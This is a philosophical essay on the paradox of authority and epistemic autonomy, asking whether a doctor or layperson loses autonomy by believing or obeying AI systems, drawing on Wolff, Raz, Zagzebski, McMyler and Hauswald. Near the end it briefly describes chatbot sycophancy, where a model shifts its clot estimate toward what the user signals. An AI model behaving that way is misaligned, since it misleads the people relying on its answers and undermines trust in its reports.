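# Believing what an AI says and doing what it tells you: epistemic autonomy and the paradox of authority

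## Believing, obeying and the paradox of authority

The paradox of authority is an argument in moral and political philosophy that nobody can both obey an authority and remain autonomous. Obeying means setting aside one's own judgement, while an autonomous person is usually understood as someone who acts on her own judgement. Philosophers developed the argument mainly for states and their laws, but much of what people take from others is information, such as a diagnosis or a forecast. The corresponding ideal for belief is epistemic autonomy, which means governing one's own beliefs. Philosophers dispute whether it requires people to work things out for themselves. AI systems now supply both information and instructions, often together, so it has become a practical question whether people lose autonomy by believing these systems as they would by obeying them.

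A patient arrives short of breath at a hospital that uses an AI system to read scans and patient records. A ward doctor has to decide whether to give a blood thinner, which helps if there is a clot but can cause dangerous bleeding either way. The system might show her one of three messages: "there is a 20% chance of a clot", "I would treat", or "start the drug".

"There is a 20% chance of a clot" is a claim about what is the case. It doesn't mention the drug, and a doctor who accepts it still has to weigh that chance against the risk of bleeding and the patient's wishes. "I would treat" is advice, which recommends an act but leaves the decision to the hearer. "Start the drug" is a directive, which tells someone to do something and is meant to settle the matter. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, observes that a parent's instructions, a householder's order to keep out of a room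 and a judge's ruling all go well beyond requests and advice, and that people have often found this offensive. Wording alone does not determine which kind an output is. If the hospital disciplines every doctor who departs from "I would treat", that output works as a directive.

To defer is to believe or do something because someone or something else says so, without judging the matter on its merits. The ward doctor defers in belief if she accepts the 20% on the screen without making her own estimate. She defers in action if she starts the drug because the system tells her to. If she studies the scan, reaches her own view and then notices that the system's output matches it, she has not deferred, although an observer would see her give the same drug.

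Authority can likewise be epistemic or practical. An epistemic authority is a source that a person has reason to believe on a subject instead of working out the answer herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls this "theoretical authority" and gives the example of a doctor's diagnosis, which gives the patient a reason to believe that she has the disease. A practical authority is a source whose directives give others binding reasons to act, as when a government sets a speed limit and drivers acquire a duty to keep to it. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and the making of law, draws the same distinction between reasons for belief and reasons for action. It adds that authority is always over somebody and about something. A system that reads chest scans very well may have no authority on whether a dying patient should go to intensive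 care.

A person can have one kind of authority without the other. A retired radiologist visiting the ward may know more about clots than anyone in the building, but nobody there has to do what he says. The head of the department may have the right to give orders while knowing less about the scan than the people who carry them out.

### The argument in steps

The paradox concerns directives. Call a directive authoritative if it really does bind the person who receives it. Then the argument runs:

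1. An autonomous agent does only what she herself judges she has most reason to do.
2. An authoritative directive gives her a reason to do what it prescribes because the authority issued it, whatever she judges she has most reason to do.
3. The directive either agrees with her judgement or conflicts with it.
4. If it agrees, she would have done the same thing without it, and the directive is idle.
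5. If it conflicts, she can follow it only by doing something other than what she judges she has most reason to do.
6. So a directive is either idle or asks her to stop being autonomous, and no directive can have authority over an agent who remains so.

Suppose the ward doctor has examined the patient and thinks the drug is too risky. If she is then told "Start the drug", she is in step 5. If she had already decided to give the drug, the same instruction would have put her in step 4.

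Something close to step 2 is part of the ordinary idea of authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists hold that a legitimate directive gives a "content-independent" reason, one that comes from who issued the directive and in what form, not from the merits of the act. *On the Pluralist Critique of Authority* (2023) infers that authority entails deference, since the subject has to act as directed whether or not she agrees. A law, for example, has to bind even the people who disagree with it.

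Step 3 is more open to challenge. At four in the morning the ward doctor may have no judgement for the directive to agree or conflict with. Keeping the argument requires adding that an autonomous agent ought to form one. That is a demanding idea of autonomy, and roughly the one held by the philosopher who made the argument famous.

### Wolff's version

In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, from his book *In Defense of Anarchism*, Robert Paul Wolff (1970) defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. He distinguishes it from both power and persuasion. A thief with a gun can make Wolff hand over his wallet, but Wolff does not think the thief has a right to it, whereas he normally pays his taxes believing that the government has a right to them. If an order merely makes someone see that she ought to do the thing anyway, she is acting on an argument, which a friend or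 her own conscience could also have brought to her attention.

Wolff defines obedience in the strict sense as "doing what he tells you to do because he tells you to do it". If a ward doctor sees an instruction on her screen to start a drug, checks the scan, and starts the drug because the scan supports it, she has not obeyed in Wolff's sense, since the instruction was not her reason for acting.

Wolff argues that authority conflicts with autonomy, a notion he takes from Kant. He holds that because people can choose how they act and can reason about their choices, they have a standing obligation to take responsibility for what they do. Taking responsibility means trying to determine what one ought to do, which involves gaining knowledge, reflecting on motives, predicting outcomes and criticising principles. It doesn't guarantee the right answer. A responsible person may listen to advice as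 long as she determines for herself whether it is good, so Wolff has no objection to "I would treat". But the final decision has to be hers, and he writes that for the autonomous person "there is no such thing, strictly speaking, as a command".

Wolff concludes that no state has the authority it claims, because the state claims a right to rule and each person's primary obligation is to refuse to be ruled. He calls this philosophical anarchism. He still expects people to keep most laws most of the time, for the kind of reasons that lead a tourist to keep the laws of the country she is visiting, such as prudence and the value of public order. Gur (2024) points out in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* that Wolff does not infer from the state's illegitimacy that anyone has a duty to resist it.

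One can question the link between authority and obedience before considering autonomy. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of whether a right to rule must always bring an obligation to obey, or whether it might be only a permission to use force. Some theorists define political authority as only that permission. This definition may help defend the authority of a government, which has police, but it does little to support a directive on a screen, because the doctor is supposed to follow it.

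Wolff tests his definition with the example of a sinking ship. The captain is giving orders for manning the lifeboats, and the other passengers are obeying him because he is the captain. A passenger may decide to do as he says too, since disobedience would cause harmful confusion. Wolff denies that she is obeying, because she would make the same decision, for exactly the same reasons, if some other passenger had started shouting orders and people had begun to follow them. Similarly, if the nurses and the pharmacy on the ward have all begun to act on "start the drug", and reversing course would cause confusion with its own risks, the doctor may sensibly go along without granting the system any right to direct her.

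The captain example also bears on step 4. His orders are not idle, because they change what the other passengers do and therefore what this passenger has reason to do. So the paradox can't be that directives make no difference to autonomous people. They can make a great deal of difference as facts about the situation, but Wolff rules out their making a difference as directives.

A directive can also serve as evidence. A doctor who reads "start the drug" may infer that the system would not have produced this unless the scan pointed to a clot. She then raises her own estimate of the chance of a clot and decides on that basis. She has treated the directive as a claim, so by Wolff's definition she is still not obeying.

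Wolff's other example points the opposite way. When he places himself in his doctor's hands, he commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, but only in matters of health. He considers this a reasonable forfeiture of autonomy, and even wonders whether it is ever reasonable *not* to forfeit autonomy in a world so full of technical expertise. This is a large concession, because if autonomy is every person's primary obligation and it is still reasonable to forfeit it to anyone who knows enough medicine, then expertise can at least sometimes justify a forfeiture that, in his view, the state's authority cannot. Wolff does not explain here why this justification should not extend beyond cases like the doctor's.

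Wolff insists, though, that a person who gives up her autonomy by submitting to another's will remains responsible for what she does. Gur connects the puzzle to a remark by Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his experiments on obedience, that the most far-reaching consequence of submitting to authority is the disappearance of a *sense* of responsibility. On Wolff's view, people remain responsible even when they no longer feel that they are, so the doctor who followed the on-screen instruction to give the drug is still responsible for giving it.

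### Raz's reply

The most influential answer comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as how anyone could be justified in "subjecting one's will to that of another". His account is known as the service conception because it holds that a legitimate authority serves the people under it by helping them act on reasons they already have. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 10 Raz, "Authority and Justification"* sets out the three theses that make up the account.

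According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. For example, a directive to start a drug should be based on the chance of a clot, the danger of bleeding and whatever else bears on this patient, not on the hospital's wish to use up its stock.

Under Raz's normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that one party has legitimate authority over a person is to show that she will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her if she accepts that party's directives as binding than if she tries to follow those reasons directly. Authority on this test depends on the person and the subject matter, so the same system could pass for a first-year doctor and fail for a specialist.

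According to the preemption thesis, a legitimate directive gives a person a reason that excludes and replaces some of her other reasons, rather than one to be weighed alongside them. Raz bases this on a distinction between two levels of reasons. First-order reasons are the ordinary ones that people weigh against each other. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, *for* some other reason, and an exclusionary reason is a second-order reason not to act on certain considerations. The ward doctor may still think about the bleeding risk, but if the directive has authority, she should not act on her own weighing of that risk.

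The MIT notes illustrate this with parents who tell a child not to open the door to strangers. The parents have already considered the reasons for and against opening it. If the child adds their instruction to his own tally of reasons, he counts some reasons twice. And if he opens the door whenever his tally favours it, he loses the benefit of his parents' better judgment about such things.

To illustrate the second point, suppose that over 100 patients the ward doctor, deciding alone, would make the right choice for 80, and that the system's directives are right for 90. If she follows a directive only when she already agrees with it, she is right 80 times, as if the system did not exist. If she always follows it, she is right 90 times. She could expect to do better still by overriding it selectively only if she had some way of telling in advance when she is right and it is wrong. Suppose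 they disagree about 30 patients. The only options are to treat or not, so exactly one of them is right in each case. Given their records, the system must be right in 20 of these cases and she in 10, so without a way to tell which are which, she has a one in three chance of being right each time she overrides it.

This is Raz's answer to step 6. The doctor who follows the directive acts against her own view of the case, as step 5 says, but she doesn't act against reason, because she complies with her reasons most often by following the better judge. She still uses her own judgement, but to decide whose answer to act on rather than whether this patient should have the drug.

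The case for deferring to an AI system depends on whether it is the better judge, and medicine is a favourable setting for testing that. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) notes that statistical studies and randomised controlled trials can measure the accuracy of medical machine guidance over time, but warns that empirical verification, trust and aligned interests are often missing where computational systems exercise power over people. A hospital with trial results has evidence for applying the normal justification thesis, which an agency lacks if it scores benefit claimants with a system nobody has tested.

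On Raz's account, as MIT OpenCourseWare explains it, people have no reason to obey a law that clearly fails to reflect the reasons behind it. Examples range from a stop sign in an empty desert to the American fugitive slave laws of 1850, which required citizens to help catch people escaping slavery. The obligation to obey may also lapse in circumstances the authority could not have foreseen, and reasons the authority never took into account can outweigh its directive. If the patient had brain surgery last week and the record has not reached the system, the ward doctor should not feel bound to obey it.

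Raz also answers the charge of idleness in step 4. Often the reasons do not determine a single act. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, but everyone needs the same rule, and a law can supply it. If two drugs are equally good for a patient, a directive naming one can give the ward team a common plan.

Gur credits Raz with accepting the moral standing that Wolff gives to autonomy and arguing that authority is compatible with it. But Gur thinks that even if Raz's reply succeeds, some of the tension remains, because one aspect of a person's autonomy has to give way to another. That seems right about the doctor on the ward, who still decides whom to follow but no longer decides what to do for this patient. Raz allowed for such a loss by adding his "independence condition", under which authority is legitimate only over matters where getting the answer right is more important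 than deciding for oneself.

Owens raises a different objection. In his last extended treatment of authority, Raz conceded that subjecting one's will to another's "is not merely a matter of not deciding for oneself". A person who tosses a coin also gives up deciding, but she submits to nobody. The service conception explains why it can be wise to let something else settle the matter, but it is less clear that it explains why anyone may *require* this. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, finds a "deep tension" within the theory between the idea that authority must be justified separately for each subject, according to what that subject is in a position to know, and the idea that once justified it excludes the subject's other reasons. The doctor on the ward, for example, has to examine her own competence to find out whether the directive binds her, and if it does, she must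 not act on her own judgment of the case.

### The same argument for belief

The MIT notes also raise the worry that Raz's account does too little to separate practical authorities from theoretical ones, and so makes a government look like an adviser. The normal justification thesis requires only that a person do better by following a source, a test that a reliable adviser or instrument could pass. This is a defect in a theory of the state, but it makes the theory easy to apply to belief, as the philosopher Linda Zagzebski has done. McMyler, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, quotes her view that the conscientious course is sometimes to let another person "stand in for me" in the search for truth.

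Other theorists, among them Heidi Hurd, try to avoid the paradox by appealing to belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they find the idea of practical authority incoherent and treat political authorities as theoretical authorities, sources of knowledge about what people's duties are. This helps only if belief does not face the same problem as obedience. McMyler sees a parallel between accepting testimony and following an authoritative directive. Wolff says little about the question beyond briefly contrasting learning from a mathematician with learning from an explorer.

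The way to find out is to write the argument again with "believe" in place of "do", and a claim in place of a directive:

1. An autonomous thinker believes only what she herself judges she has most reason to believe.
2. An authoritative claim gives her a reason to believe what it states because the authority made it, whatever she judges she has most reason to believe.
3. The claim either agrees with her judgement or conflicts with it.
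4. If it agrees, she would have believed the same thing without it, and the claim is idle.
5. If it conflicts, she can accept it only by believing something other than what she judges she has most reason to believe.
6. So a claim is either idle or asks her to stop being autonomous, and no claim can have authority over a thinker who remains so.

Suppose the ward doctor has examined the patient and put the chance of a clot at 5%, and then sees the system's estimate of 20%. If she replaces her figure with the system's, does she give up the same thing she would give up by following its instruction to start a drug she thought the patient should not have?

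## Zagzebski's account of epistemic authority and whether an AI fits it

On Linda Zagzebski's account, the ward doctor can replace her 5% with the system's 20% and still govern her own beliefs. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) summarises the argument of her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) and answers its critics. Zagzebski grants that the final authority over the self is the self, as Wolff would insist, and argues that anyone who accepts this should believe some things on authority. She goes further than saying that authority and autonomy can coexist: "Believing on authority is a demand of conscientious self-governance."

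### From self-trust to authority

Her argument starts from the difficulty of checking one's own mind. The ward doctor can check her memory of a patient against the notes, but then she relies on her eyes, and if she asks a colleague whether she has read the notes correctly, she relies on her ears. Zagzebski (2017) explains in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that nobody can tell whether a perception or belief fits the world without using other states of mind that are open to the same doubt. Everyone therefore has to trust their own faculties before they have any independent evidence that those faculties work. She doesn't claim to have refuted the sceptic, but she thinks this trust is rational as well as unavoidable, because she takes being rational to mean doing better what people do naturally.

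Zagzebski calls people epistemically conscientious when they use their faculties as well as they can to find out what is true. The usual sign of a mistake is a conflict between states of mind, as when they seem to remember turning off the sprinklers and then hear them come on. On her account, the only test of a belief is whether it survives this kind of careful reflection, now and in the future. She defines a reason for a belief as whatever a conscientiously reflective person sees as indicating that the belief is true.

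Zagzebski then extends this trust to other people. The doctor trusts her own faculties without prior proof, and other people have faculties of the same general kind, so it would be inconsistent of her to trust hers merely because they are hers. Zagzebski concludes that another person's belief always gives the doctor some reason to share it, though other considerations may easily defeat that reason. The reason is stronger if the person formed the belief conscientiously. Charity Anderson objected that this commits people to very little, since most people are not conscientious most of the time. Zagzebski replied that she takes no position on how many beliefs the principle would change. She compares its effect to the difference between presuming a defendant innocent and demanding that he prove his innocence.

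An AI system probably does not benefit from this step. The doctor owes a stranger some initial trust because the stranger perceives and reasons much as she does, whereas a program that turns a scan into a probability may work quite differently. A language model's ability to write as people do is weak evidence that it has similar faculties, though it may pick up some human ways of reasoning from the vast body of human writing it learns from. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources of information and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. The case for trusting an AI therefore has to come later in the argument, from evidence of how well it performs.

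That evidence matters once the doctor asks who does better than she does. She may conscientiously judge that someone else is more likely than she is to get the truth about clots. The judgement comes from the same faculties she already trusts, so she can't dismiss it without distrusting herself. At this point Zagzebski adapts Raz's normal justification thesis to belief, and she gives two answers to what would justify taking another's belief as authoritative:

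- **The truth thesis:** I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one if I believe what the authority believes than if I try to work the matter out myself.
- **The reflection thesis:** I conscientiously judge that the belief I take from the authority is more likely to survive my own conscientious reflection than one I work out myself.

If the doctor's judgement about a source meets either condition, Zagzebski holds that she should treat its belief as a preemptive reason. Her preemption thesis is that an authority's believing something is a reason for me to believe it too, and that this reason replaces my other reasons on the question and does not simply join them. (The thesis has many opponents, who think the authority's word should count as strong evidence among the rest.)

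Both of Zagzebski's theses rest on the believer's own judgement, whereas Raz's test is whether she would in fact do better by following the authority. On Zagzebski's account, a doctor can conscientiously judge that a system is better than she is when it is in fact worse. She is then rational to believe it, but she will be wrong more often than if she relied on herself.

The truth thesis needs some interpretation for an estimate like 20%, because a single patient either has a clot or doesn't. A natural reading is that the system's estimates match how often clots occur. Suppose that in a trial, clots were found in about 20 of every 100 patients whose risk the system put at 20%, and in about 15 of every 100 whose risk doctors put at 5%. The system's estimates would be right on average and the doctors' too low. The system also has to distinguish patients who are more likely to have a clot from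 those who are less likely, since giving everyone the hospital average would match the frequencies but help no one.

Zagzebski includes the reflection thesis, though it may look redundant beside this, because people have no access to the truth except through their own reflection. The thesis also extends more easily to moral and religious beliefs, which no follow-up scan can settle. She writes that to believe something is to make a bet on one's future reasons. The doctor who adopts the 20% figure expects to still believe it after the laboratory results arrive and she talks to the radiologist.

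Four reviewers of the book, to whom Zagzebski replied in 2017, objected that there is more than one way to make a belief survive. They imagined a father who cannot accept that his son has died in a war. He restores harmony in his mind by giving up whatever conflicts with the belief that his son is alive. Zagzebski answers that the father isn't being conscientious, because he must keep inventing reasons why sources he has always trusted are now mistaken. He is therefore protecting the belief and no longer trying to find out whether it is true.

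Zagzebski's answer works for the father because he keeps encountering contrary evidence. It works less well if the source of a belief also supplies the evidence people later use to check it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models increasingly pursue epistemic goals on their own and shape the knowledge people share, often replacing ordinary search. Suppose the doctor takes an estimate from one of these systems, asks the same system to summarise the literature, and then has it draft her questions for the radiologist. Even if she is conscientious throughout, her belief may survive all her reflection and still be false. For AI, then, the truth thesis is the safer test wherever someone has measured outcomes independently.

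### Does the doctor still govern her beliefs?

The argument against believing on authority depends on its fifth step, in which accepting a conflicting claim means believing against one's own judgement of the reasons. Zagzebski's definition of a reason removes this conflict. She defines reasons as what a person conscientiously sees as indicating the truth, so "a conscientious judgment can never go against the balance of one's reasons". Once the doctor has judged that the system's estimates indicate the truth better than her own, she has most reason to believe 20%. Her 5% was the right estimate from her examination alone, but if she kept it now, she would be ignoring her own judgement that the system's estimates are better.

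This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on the definition. If anyone who reflects as carefully as she can counts as governing herself, then so does a person whose upbringing has badly distorted her sense of whom to trust. The reviewers raised the case of prejudice, which people often don't notice in themselves and may have learned from their communities. Zagzebski accepts the point and argues that it makes trust in outsiders more important, since outsiders are usually the ones who reveal a community's biases, and a community has no more reason than an individual to trust only itself. When the philosopher John Cottingham pressed a similar worry about moral and religious authorities, Zagzebski called it a serious danger and said that she saw no better alternative than trusting the wisest people and our ability to identify them. Hospitals have a better alternative when the question is about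 clots, because they can scan the patients again and count the clots.

Much therefore depends on what the judgement "this source does better than I do" is based on. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a tension between using evidence to pick out an authority and then believing it on its authority. If the doctor assesses the system by comparing its answers with hers, she will count every disagreement as its error and can never find it better than she is. If she asks the system how accurate it is, she is already taking its word. She needs evidence independent of both the system and her own view of the cases, such as a good clinical trial on patients like hers. Someone who asks a chatbot about tenancy law usually has no such evidence, and her judgement that it knows more than she does may rest on little besides its fluency. She could be right, but she has a much weaker claim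 to be governing her own beliefs.

The believer also needs to be able to withdraw her trust. Zagzebski limits an authority to the questions on which the believer judges it superior, and she insists that the reasons it displaces "do not disappear and they are not ignored". They still support other beliefs. Suppose the doctor has noticed that the patient's oxygen level is normal. She no longer uses this to estimate the chance of a clot, but it is still her reason for thinking that the patient doesn't need oxygen.

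Her discussion of religious authority shows how trust can shrink. A church member may conscientiously conclude that one of the church's teachings doesn't fit with the rest of what she believes and has experienced, and that the church is therefore no more likely than she is to be right on this matter. If she concludes this often, Zagzebski says, her general confidence in the church will weaken. Likewise, the doctor could stop accepting the system's estimates for patients who have just had surgery if she learned that it does badly with them. But critics of preemption doubt, among other things, that she would ever notice the problem, since she has set aside her own reasons on the question.

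Zagzebski does not think people must be able to choose whether to preempt. In her 2017 reply she says that a person who cannot preempt when she reasonably judges the source to be better is to that extent unable to be rational. So on her view, governing one's beliefs means making sure they are responsive to one's careful reflection, and has little to do with deciding what to believe. Wolff's autonomous person also settles each question on its merits, which the doctor who takes the 20% has not done for this patient. Zagzebski would say the doctor lacks self-reliance, an ideal she thinks has only weak arguments behind it. If she is right to separate self-reliance from self-government, the step from "I judge this source better" to "I still govern my beliefs" holds for the doctor with the trial results but is much shakier for the tenant with the chatbot.

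### What a navigation system leaves out

So far nothing in the argument requires the authority to be a person. Zagzebski wrote in her book that her account "applies to inanimate objects like GPS systems, thermometers, and other instruments". McMyler thinks this exposes a gap.

McMyler's doubts begin with cases in which nobody says anything. In one of Zagzebski's examples, a person wants to attend a lecture but doesn't know where the room is, so she follows some people she knows are going there. Their belief about where the room is counts as authoritative for her, although they have told her nothing. McMyler compares this with copying a neighbour's gardening techniques. He may admire the neighbour and do whatever she does, but he isn't obeying her, because she hasn't told him to do anything. On Raz's account, authority is a power that people exercise through acts such as ordering, which they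 generally perform in order to change what others have reason to do, and holding a belief isn't an act of that kind.

McMyler accepts that a driver may take the next exit because her navigation device indicates it, and may even let the indication replace her own reasoning about the route. But he denies that she is obeying the device, because she has not subjected her will to it in the way people do when they let another person decide what they will do. If an instrument can supply a preemptive reason without anyone submitting to it, then preemption can't be what makes authority troubling. McMyler thinks the trouble lies in freely submitting to another *agent*, and he complains that both Raz and Zagzebski lose sight of this.

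In Zagzebski's own chapter on testimony, McMyler finds a reason to think this applies to belief too, although believing a climate scientist can look much like believing a thermometer. A person who tells someone something asks to be trusted, and in return takes over part of the hearer's responsibility for believing conscientiously. Only agents can share responsibility in this way, and McMyler thinks orders work similarly.

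In her reply, Zagzebski still holds that a navigation system can have authority, but she no longer claims that authority consists only in preemption. Someone who knows better than she does how to reach her goals has that knowledge before saying anything, so a source can satisfy the justification thesis without telling anyone anything. This is why an inanimate object can be authoritative for her. But she agrees that the relation between persons makes a person's authority stronger than a navigation system's. This relation also explains why people have so often worried that authority threatens autonomy, because when she obeys a person, she writes, "I am submitting to that person". The power to give preemptive reasons is therefore not enough for authority "in its most interesting sense".

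The doctor on the ward can therefore have excellent reason to let the system's estimate replace hers without submitting to anyone. If submission is what threatens autonomy, and there is nobody in the system to submit to, then she is in the same position as the driver and the paradox hardly arises. This helps the case for believing accurate machines. However, a radiologist who tells the doctor that there is a 20% chance of a clot takes on some of the responsibility for getting it right, whereas nobody has vouched for the system's figure for this patient, even though relying on it may give her better odds of being right.

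The claim that nobody submits to the machine is also less obvious for a chatbot than for a navigation device. A chatbot answers in sentences, responds to objections and adjusts its answer to the person asking. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments people take on by speaking are always directed between speakers, and that users cannot make sense of their exchanges with a chatbot unless they attribute those commitments to it. On that view, the user would treat the machine as having vouched for its answer when it may be incapable of doing so. She would have the attitude of submission with no one to submit to. It is hard to say whether this is worse for her autonomy than submitting to a person, who can abuse her submission but can also take the blame.

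The authority may also come from people. McMyler considers in passing whether an instrument could have authority derived from its designers. If the hospital requires doctors to record the system's figure as the working estimate, a doctor who complies is submitting to the hospital, whatever she thinks of the machine.

### Can a machine be an epistemic authority at all?

Philosophers of AI mostly argue about authority without separating reliance from submission, which explains some of their disagreement. On the standard view, an epistemic authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice. Knowing requires believing, so if AI systems have no beliefs, they cannot be authorities, however accurate they are. Rico Hauswald took up this argument in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (*Social Epistemology*, 2025). According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines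 or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald saw three possible responses: deny that language models are authorities, grant them beliefs, or change the standard view.

Hauswald changed the standard view. On his account, to defer to a system is to take its outputs as indicators of truth strong enough for the user to adopt the attitude they suggest. The outputs qualify if they are reliably related to the truth of the claims in question. This definition is functional. It concerns what the source does for the user and leaves open what goes on inside it, so the clot system could satisfy it without believing anything.

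Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, reaches a similar conclusion using Christoph Jäger's definition of authority. A source is an authority for a person, in some domain and relative to some goal, if she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach that goal, and if it is able to do so because it is in a much better epistemic position than she is. Unlike Zagzebski's theses, this definition requires the source to be better in fact, so a bad system would not be an authority for a doctor even if she trusted it conscientiously. The definition also makes authority relative to the person, so a system might be an authority for a junior doctor but not for a chest radiologist.

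Lange points out that some AI systems already give reliable advice, outperform people in narrow fields, and relate to their users as experts do to laypeople. They are also opaque, as experts often are to the people who consult them. It seems so plausible to him that AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities that he takes this as a reason to reject any account on which authorities must have beliefs. But the intuition may only be that people are right to *rely* on these systems, and a defender of the standard view can agree with that.

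Some of what Lange reports about AI is out of date. He says that it still struggles with complex reasoning and competition-level mathematics, but by late 2026 AI systems had solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. He also writes that artificial authorities "do not exhibit hesitation, self-doubt, or accessible reasoning processes". Leading language models now often write out reasoning before they answer, and they can decline to answer or indicate uncertainty. The written reasoning isn't always a full record of how a model reached its answer, so the doctor can't read it quite as she would a colleague's explanation, but she can examine more than the answer alone.

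These corrections strengthen the case that some systems are in a better position than their users. They do less to overturn Lange's conclusion that few current systems qualify as authorities, because he requires more than ability. A system must also show sustained accuracy in its domain, allow continuing checks on its reliability, and let users detect when to withhold trust. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation. A general-purpose model that nobody has tested on clots would not come close, however capable it was.

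Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition is too broad. A tree's rings indicate its age reliably enough for anyone to base a belief on them, so the definition would make them an epistemic authority on its age. Bell thinks this is plainly unacceptable because it reduces authority to reliability.

Jäger's definition excludes the tree, since a tree isn't *prepared* to help anyone. But if being prepared means being willing, it may exclude the clot system too. We could distinguish the two without attributing a mind to the machine by comparing the range of questions each can settle. Tree rings bear on the tree's age and a few other matters, and the reader has to know how to count them. A good medical model can take an open range of questions and return an answer that the user can simply believe. This is still a difference in function, so Hauswald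 could adopt it. Zagzebski might not see the need, since she has already admitted the thermometer.

Mizrahi objects on other grounds, giving two arguments against treating language models as authorities that deserve "epistemic respect". One is that they are bullshit machines, in the philosophers' sense of producing talk without concern for whether it is true. Hauswald replies in *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, published by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in 2026. The title's question is fair, since a thermometer has no concern for the truth and still measures the temperature correctly. In *AI and Bullshit*, Pritchard argues that the outputs of generative AI are not strictly bullshit, though he sees significant parallels between the epistemic defects of the two. For the doctor deciding whether to believe a figure, how often the model is wrong matters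 more than whether its output counts as bullshit.

Mizrahi's other argument is that language models should not have the status of epistemic authorities if they cannot take responsibility for their outputs and nobody can hold them to account. As a reason not to believe an AI, this would also rule out believing a thermometer, which nobody can hold to account either. It is better as an argument about the relation McMyler described. A speaker who vouches for a claim can apologise, explain herself or lose her standing, and the hearer is entitled to expect this. If epistemic respect means treating a source as a party to that relation, Mizrahi has good grounds for refusing it to a language model. Hauswald can accept this and still maintain that the model's outputs are strong enough indicators to believe.

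Accountability also has a practical benefit that the thermometer comparison hides. The prospect of blame makes people careful and gives others some reason to expect care from them. With an AI system, that assurance has to come from testing and from the people who deploy it. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) go further and argue that machines' "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. That seems too strong for the clot estimate if independent trials show it is accurate. It is more persuasive for a chatbot's answer to an unusual legal question, where there is no trial and a responsible person would be the main source of assurance.

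Virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities and character, offers a further case against artificial authorities. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack and intellectual abilities that they do not manifest. *New Publication*, an announcement by the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics (IBME), reports their conclusion that AI can hold only weak authority, in certain contexts. The claim about abilities is harder to defend than it was in 2024, now that AI systems produce new proofs in mathematics. Its defenders would have to say that producing such proofs does not manifest an intellectual ability unless the system also understands them.

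Ferrario and his colleagues propose that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form with it a hybrid agent that is both an expert and an authority. This fits the patient's situation well, since he defers to a doctor who uses the system, and she can explain the diagnosis and answer for it. It fits the doctor's situation less well. If she has no idea why the system gives 20% when she would have given 5%, it is hard to see how she has made it part of her thinking, and she still has to decide whether to believe it.

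Whether a source needs understanding depends on what the hearer wants from it. A source without understanding may be of little use to the doctor if she wants to understand why this patient might have a clot, but a source with a good record is enough if she wants an accurate probability by four in the morning. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, make a related distinction in reply to a critic of the comparison between AI and human experts. They say the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that AI may be a novel case of something that is both a scientific instrument and an expert.

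### Testimony or an instrument reading

Their suggestion bears on whether the doctor should regard the words on her screen as testimony, like what a colleague tells her, or as a reading, like a thermometer's. Most philosophers hold that testimony requires the speaker to intend to communicate something. Bell presumes that present AI systems have no intentions, while acknowledging that some philosophers disagree, and concludes that the systems' outputs are not strictly testimony.

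One response is to invent a new category. The philosopher Ori Freiman coined the term "AI-testimony" for output that states or implies a proposition, was produced without direct human help, and seems to its audience much like human testimony. Bell tests this definition with the case of a student who asks several language models an essay question about the collapse of the Soviet Union and submits one of the answers as her own. Her professor detects the fraud but learns something about Soviet media from the essay. Freiman's definition may exclude the essay because the student selected it, even though it seems to be the kind of case the term was meant to cover.

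Bell prefers to keep the concepts unchanged and reason about an AI as if it were a human testifier, as scientists reason about one system by studying a similar one. He takes the conditions for doing this from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, with slight changes. The human testifier and the AI must share some observable features. Those features must be what gives the human testifier the property under discussion, such as being worth believing. And there must be no known difference between the two that would prevent those features from giving the AI the same property.

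When two human experts disagree, a layperson can choose between them by looking at their past records, whether other experts agree with them, and signs of bias. These are evidence of who is likely to be right, and they work the same way for AI systems. The doctor can therefore choose between two clot systems that disagree much as she would choose between two radiologists.

The same method gives a different result for autonomy. Bell says that several human features have no counterpart in AI, including beliefs and other intentional states, sincerity, and being a proper target of resentment or disappointment. None of these affects whether 20% is a good estimate, but they are closely connected with vouching for a claim and taking responsibility for it, which is where McMyler and Zagzebski locate the relation that makes authority worrying. So the doctor can treat the system as a testifier when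 she asks whether to believe it, but she is mistaken if she uses the same comparison to decide whether she has submitted to it.

Treating the output as an instrument reading has limits too. A fixed calculator that takes in a scan and returns a probability is close to a thermometer, and the doctor can rely on it for similar reasons. A chatbot's answer depends partly on how she words the question, and Bell mentions that language models' sycophancy, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear, affects whether people are justified in relying on them. Suppose the doctor types that she is worried about bleeding and doubts there is a clot, and the chatbot's estimate is 8%. If a colleague enters the same scan and notes with the opposite worry and gets 25%, neither of them has a usable reading of the patient.

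## Whether an AI's claim replaces your own reasons or joins them

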